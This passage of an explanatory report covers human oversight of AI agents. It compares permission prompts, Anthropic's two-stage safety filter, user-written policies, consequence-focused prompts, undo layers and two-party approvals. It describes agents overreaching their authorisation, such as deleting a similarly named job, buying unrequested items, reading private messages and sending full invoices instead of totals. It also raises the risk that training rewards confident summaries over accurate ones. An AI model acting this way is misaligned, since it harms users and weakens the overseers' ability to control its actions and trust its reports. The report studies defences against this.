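The person adds so little partly because the testers did worst on the commands that the filter also missed. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the filter blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their errors had been independent of the filter's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, with a less than 1% chance of stopping six or fewer.

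The earlier formula for dependence gives the same picture. The testers missed 86.4% of all the commands (N) and 94.8% of those that the filter had missed (M), so

a = (0.948 − 0.864)/(1 − 0.864) = 0.62.

That is above 0.5, the level the THERP handbook calls high dependence. The testers' decisions didn't depend on the filter's, so the likely reason is that some commands looked harmless to both.

A person could add more if they had information the filter lacked. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite a project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, but a hired tester on an unfamiliar project may not. Wang and colleagues' main argument for keeping people involved is that even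 a perfect model has no access to a preference the user never stated.

The 5% figure is therefore probably too low for people who work on their own projects. The software could also use a better prompt, such as "Did you mean to overwrite the shared history?", instead of asking whether to allow a command.

### A filter in two stages

Anthropic's filter uses tiered detection. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt. The second stage reasons at more length about the flagged actions and releases those it finds acceptable. As in a blinded check between two people, both stages use the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence them.

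Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In one such incident, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
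| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The second stage effectively raises the threshold for blocking an action. If one action in 1,000 is overreaching, the first stage alone would block about 85 harmless actions per 1,000, and about 1% of its blocks would be correct. With both stages, the filter would block about four harmless actions per 1,000, and 17% of its blocks would be correct. The second stage prevents about 780 needless blocks for each extra overreaching action it lets through, so it is worthwhile if an overreaching action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. That assumption is easy to accept when the agent is editing scratch files but not when it can delete a customer database.

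A needless block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and finds another way to do the task. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. At the first stage's rate of needless blocks, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 when both stages are used. Using the first stage alone would bring back many of the interruptions that the filter was meant to remove. A company could limit first-stage-only filtering to commands that affect its most important systems.

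### Automating routine approvals

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic lets the filter handle routine actions. In August 2026 the filter became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

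The tester study suggests that this is better than asking a tired user about everything. But if the filter wrongly allows a high-stakes change, nobody sees a prompt, so fixed rules should send certain actions to a person whatever the filter decides. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, similarly advises against letting a language model make the final decision about how risky an action is if the model reads the same untrusted content as the request. Ordinary program rules should determine the risk, with a model's assessment as an extra input.

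Users could write such rules themselves, but an experiment suggests that they rarely use them to settle decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

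| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, or the user when the model passed the action on | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, or the user when the rule was "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps they felt protected after writing rules and looked less closely, but the study can't show that. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, so it may have differed from the others.

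Fatigue can't explain much of this result. The session took about 11 minutes, and people in the second group approved 46% of the overreaching actions although they saw only ten prompts. Many may simply have liked the agent's ideas. In the first group, 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but harmless. The study shows that people are lenient about helpful extras, which is different from failing to notice danger.

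An organisation should set the rules for critical actions itself, as either "never" or a fixed number of confirmations, rather than leave them to each user. Any lasting permissions that users grant should be narrow. In *Options, Not Clicks*, an ordinary "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool, while the redesigned version applied only within a stated boundary, such as one folder.

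### Showing the effect of an action

Even a careful reader can approve the wrong action when a prompt shows only a command. Suppose a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called "report" and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

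*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of prompt using cases like this. Each of 80 volunteers saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
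| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the user learned from the consequence statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance, although people did decide faster than with the log.

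Unsafe requests are far rarer in real work than in this experiment, so people would probably miss a larger share of them. Better prompts also take longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, the best version would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 for the short description, so that version suits a short list of important actions.

A statement of consequences can also mislead if the software behind it makes a mistake. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If the software misses a violation, the user may read a reassuring statement about a harmful action. The statement should therefore link to the records that support it, as theirs did.

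Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether and how an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions should require an extra confirmation. Of the practitioners they surveyed, 76.6% said they already looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider powers. Telling them which deletions are permanent would help them focus that attention, but the suggestion is based on interviews and a survey, not a test of such prompts.

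### Undoing changes instead of approving them

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a command to run a setup script can look routine even though the script may change any file on the computer. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so these counts don't show how often agents cause harm.

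Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end and decides whether to keep them. Undoing a command can't help once the agent has read a password, so the system prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the changes stayed in a separate layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

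This method moves many file changes from "one confirmation" to "proceed with undo", two of the five treatments for actions. It replaces many small decisions with one larger one, which may suit people better, since Claude Code users rejected far more plans than single commands. But a long list of changes is tiring to read, and a user in a hurry may accept the whole list. The method also can't recall an email, reverse a payment to a thief or close a valve before the liquid escapes.

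### Designing agents that people can oversee

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Users get tired, lose track of what the agent is doing, and gradually lose skill at work they no longer do. The paper calls on developers to give the overseer's needs the same importance as the agent's abilities.

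They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent or decide how it should behave. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could unintentionally favour confident summaries over accurate ones, which would make the next user's review worse. Treating approval as a sign of success is the same error as adjusting an alert threshold on the assumption that every approved command was safe.

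Proposed remedies include asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, grouping related actions into one review, planting known errors, rotating staff, and adding a second reviewer for consequential actions. Another recommendation is that the overseer should not benefit from the agent's output, which rules out the usual arrangement in which the person who set the task approves each step.

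Planted errors look especially practical because very few are needed to find a reviewer who has stopped reading, whereas showing that a good pair of operators misses fewer than 1% of errors takes hundreds of tests. Ten planted commands would nearly always distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% of them from one who catches 14%, the testers' average. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of measurement is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge performance.

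One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. They accept that better explanations and logs help, but argue that these are not enough, because a tired person may not read them and no screen design can replace a break. They also say that no one has yet shown that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, and that user ratings are a poor guide if users prefer answers that make them less sceptical.

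The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedies are mostly borrowed from other fields, and some have failed there. For example, physicians who recorded their own answer before seeing an AI's still changed correct answers to wrong ones. There is also still a case for automation, because if people stop only one dangerous command in seven, breaks and training would have to improve their performance enormously to match the filter on routine commands. Redesigning the approval process seems more promising for the few actions where a person's knowledge matters.

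Some oversight can happen before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers anticipated failures, configured agents to prevent them, and revised plans with the agent before it ran anything. For example, if an agent is blocked from reaching the customer database, no one has to notice and stop an attempt.

### Two approvals for one action

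Stripe, a payments company, offers what it calls two-party approval for actions by AI agents. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a designated reviewer by default receives a request when an agent tries to issue a refund, cancel a subscription or send money out of the account. The action goes ahead only if that reviewer approves it. A business using Stripe can add conditions, such as an amount above which a refund needs approval, and can require approval for changes to the rules.

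Stripe does not let users approve their own requests, but it counts the agent as one of the two parties, so only one human is needed. In a business with only one user, the owner can tell an agent to make a payment and then approve it. This protects against the agent's mistakes, but not against the owner's mistakes or dishonesty. That is reasonable for a small refund, but operating valve 14 in the control room would still require two people.

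AWS guidance lets agents read data without approval and requires one reviewer for low-risk changes. For riskier actions, such as financial transactions and deleting data, it lists approval by several reviewers as one option but doesn't require two people. AWS tools can collect the reviewers' answers. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well two people catch an agent's harmful actions.

As a rough estimate from the earlier results, two people who each stop 13.6% of dangerous commands would together stop about 25%, even if they erred independently. After 50 prompts, when each person stops only 5%, they would together stop about 10%. Adding a second signature to ordinary permission prompts would therefore double the work, and people would still stop far fewer dangerous commands than the filter.

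With the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a single reviewer approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. Two independent reviewers would both approve about 6%, or about 15% under high dependence. But a single reviewer also refused 14.2% of safe requests, and requiring approval from two independent reviewers would block about 26% of them. Blocking that many safe requests is acceptable when the action is wiping a company's only backup, but excessive when it is sending an email.

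Time limits also need to fit the action. Stripe's requests stay open for 14 days, which suits a refund but would be far too long for valve 14. AWS recommends normally blocking an action if no reviewer answers in time. That is safe when an agent requests a data deletion, but not when it requests a plant shutdown after detecting a gas leak.
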